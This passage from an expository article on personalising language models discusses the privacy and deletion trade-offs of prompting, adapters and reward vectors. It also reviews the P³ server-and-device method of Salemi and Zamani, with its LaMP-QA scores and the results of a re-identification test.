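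These limits apply to outside developers. A company can use any of the methods with its own models, so limited access doesn't explain why commercial assistants rely on prompting. The memory features that Sun and colleagues classify as prompting also have a practical advantage for companies, since remembered text can carry over to a new model. Their running cost depends largely on how much of that text goes into each prompt.

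### Privacy

Prompting a hosted model sends personal text to the provider with each request. If the full history stays on the user's device, retrieval limits this to a few items at a time, but the provider may still see most of the history over many requests. A reward vector or adapter keeps the original text out of later prompts, but a provider that trains either one must first see the user's data, and the result still contains information about the person. Tan and colleagues warn that someone might be able to recover sensitive details about a user from their adapter.

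Running everything on the user's device avoids sending data but limits the size of the model that writes the answer. Salemi and Zamani propose a compromise called P³, in which a large model on a server writes the answer and a small model on the user's device corrects it. The server receives the question but not the user's history, and drafts ten tokens at a time. The small model has the retrieved history in its prompt and checks each token in turn. It accepts any token it rates at least 5% as likely as its own first choice. Otherwise, it substitutes its own choice, discards the rest of the draft and returns the corrected text to the server.

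The table shows average scores on *LaMP-QA*, multiplied by 100, for two pairs of models.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 14B and 3B | Gemma 3, 12B and 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with history | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Large model without history | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| P³ | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Large model with history | 49.2 | 64.0 |

Salemi and Zamani report that P³ performs 90% to 96% as well as sending the history to the server, but that percentage includes performance the large model would have had without any history. P³ keeps 56% of the improvement from adding the history when the model is Qwen, and 43% when it is Gemma.

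In a privacy test, a strong language model tried to identify the user from five similar profiles. It was right 22.5% of the time with an ordinary unpersonalised answer and 24% with P³, compared with 20% for guessing. It also tried to infer a personal attribute, such as occupation or religion, from five options, and was right about 55% of the time without personalisation and 58.5% with P³. The extra leakage appears small, though 200 examples are too few to measure such differences precisely. The 55% is more worrying, because it means a question and an unpersonalised answer already reveal a good deal about the user. The test also covers only single exchanges, while a real provider can combine many from the same person.

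P³ also adds work on the user's side. The small model wrote only 9.2% of the final tokens but had to check the rest. A 500-token answer drafted ten tokens at a time needs at least 50 exchanges between the device and the server, and every correction adds to that number by shortening a draft.

Deleting information is simplest when a service stores it as text. If our researcher removes a paper from her profile, later prompts won't include it. To remove the paper's influence from her adapter, the service would have to retrain the adapter without it. If her choices also helped to train a shared reward model, deleting her vector would not remove their effect on the shared weights.
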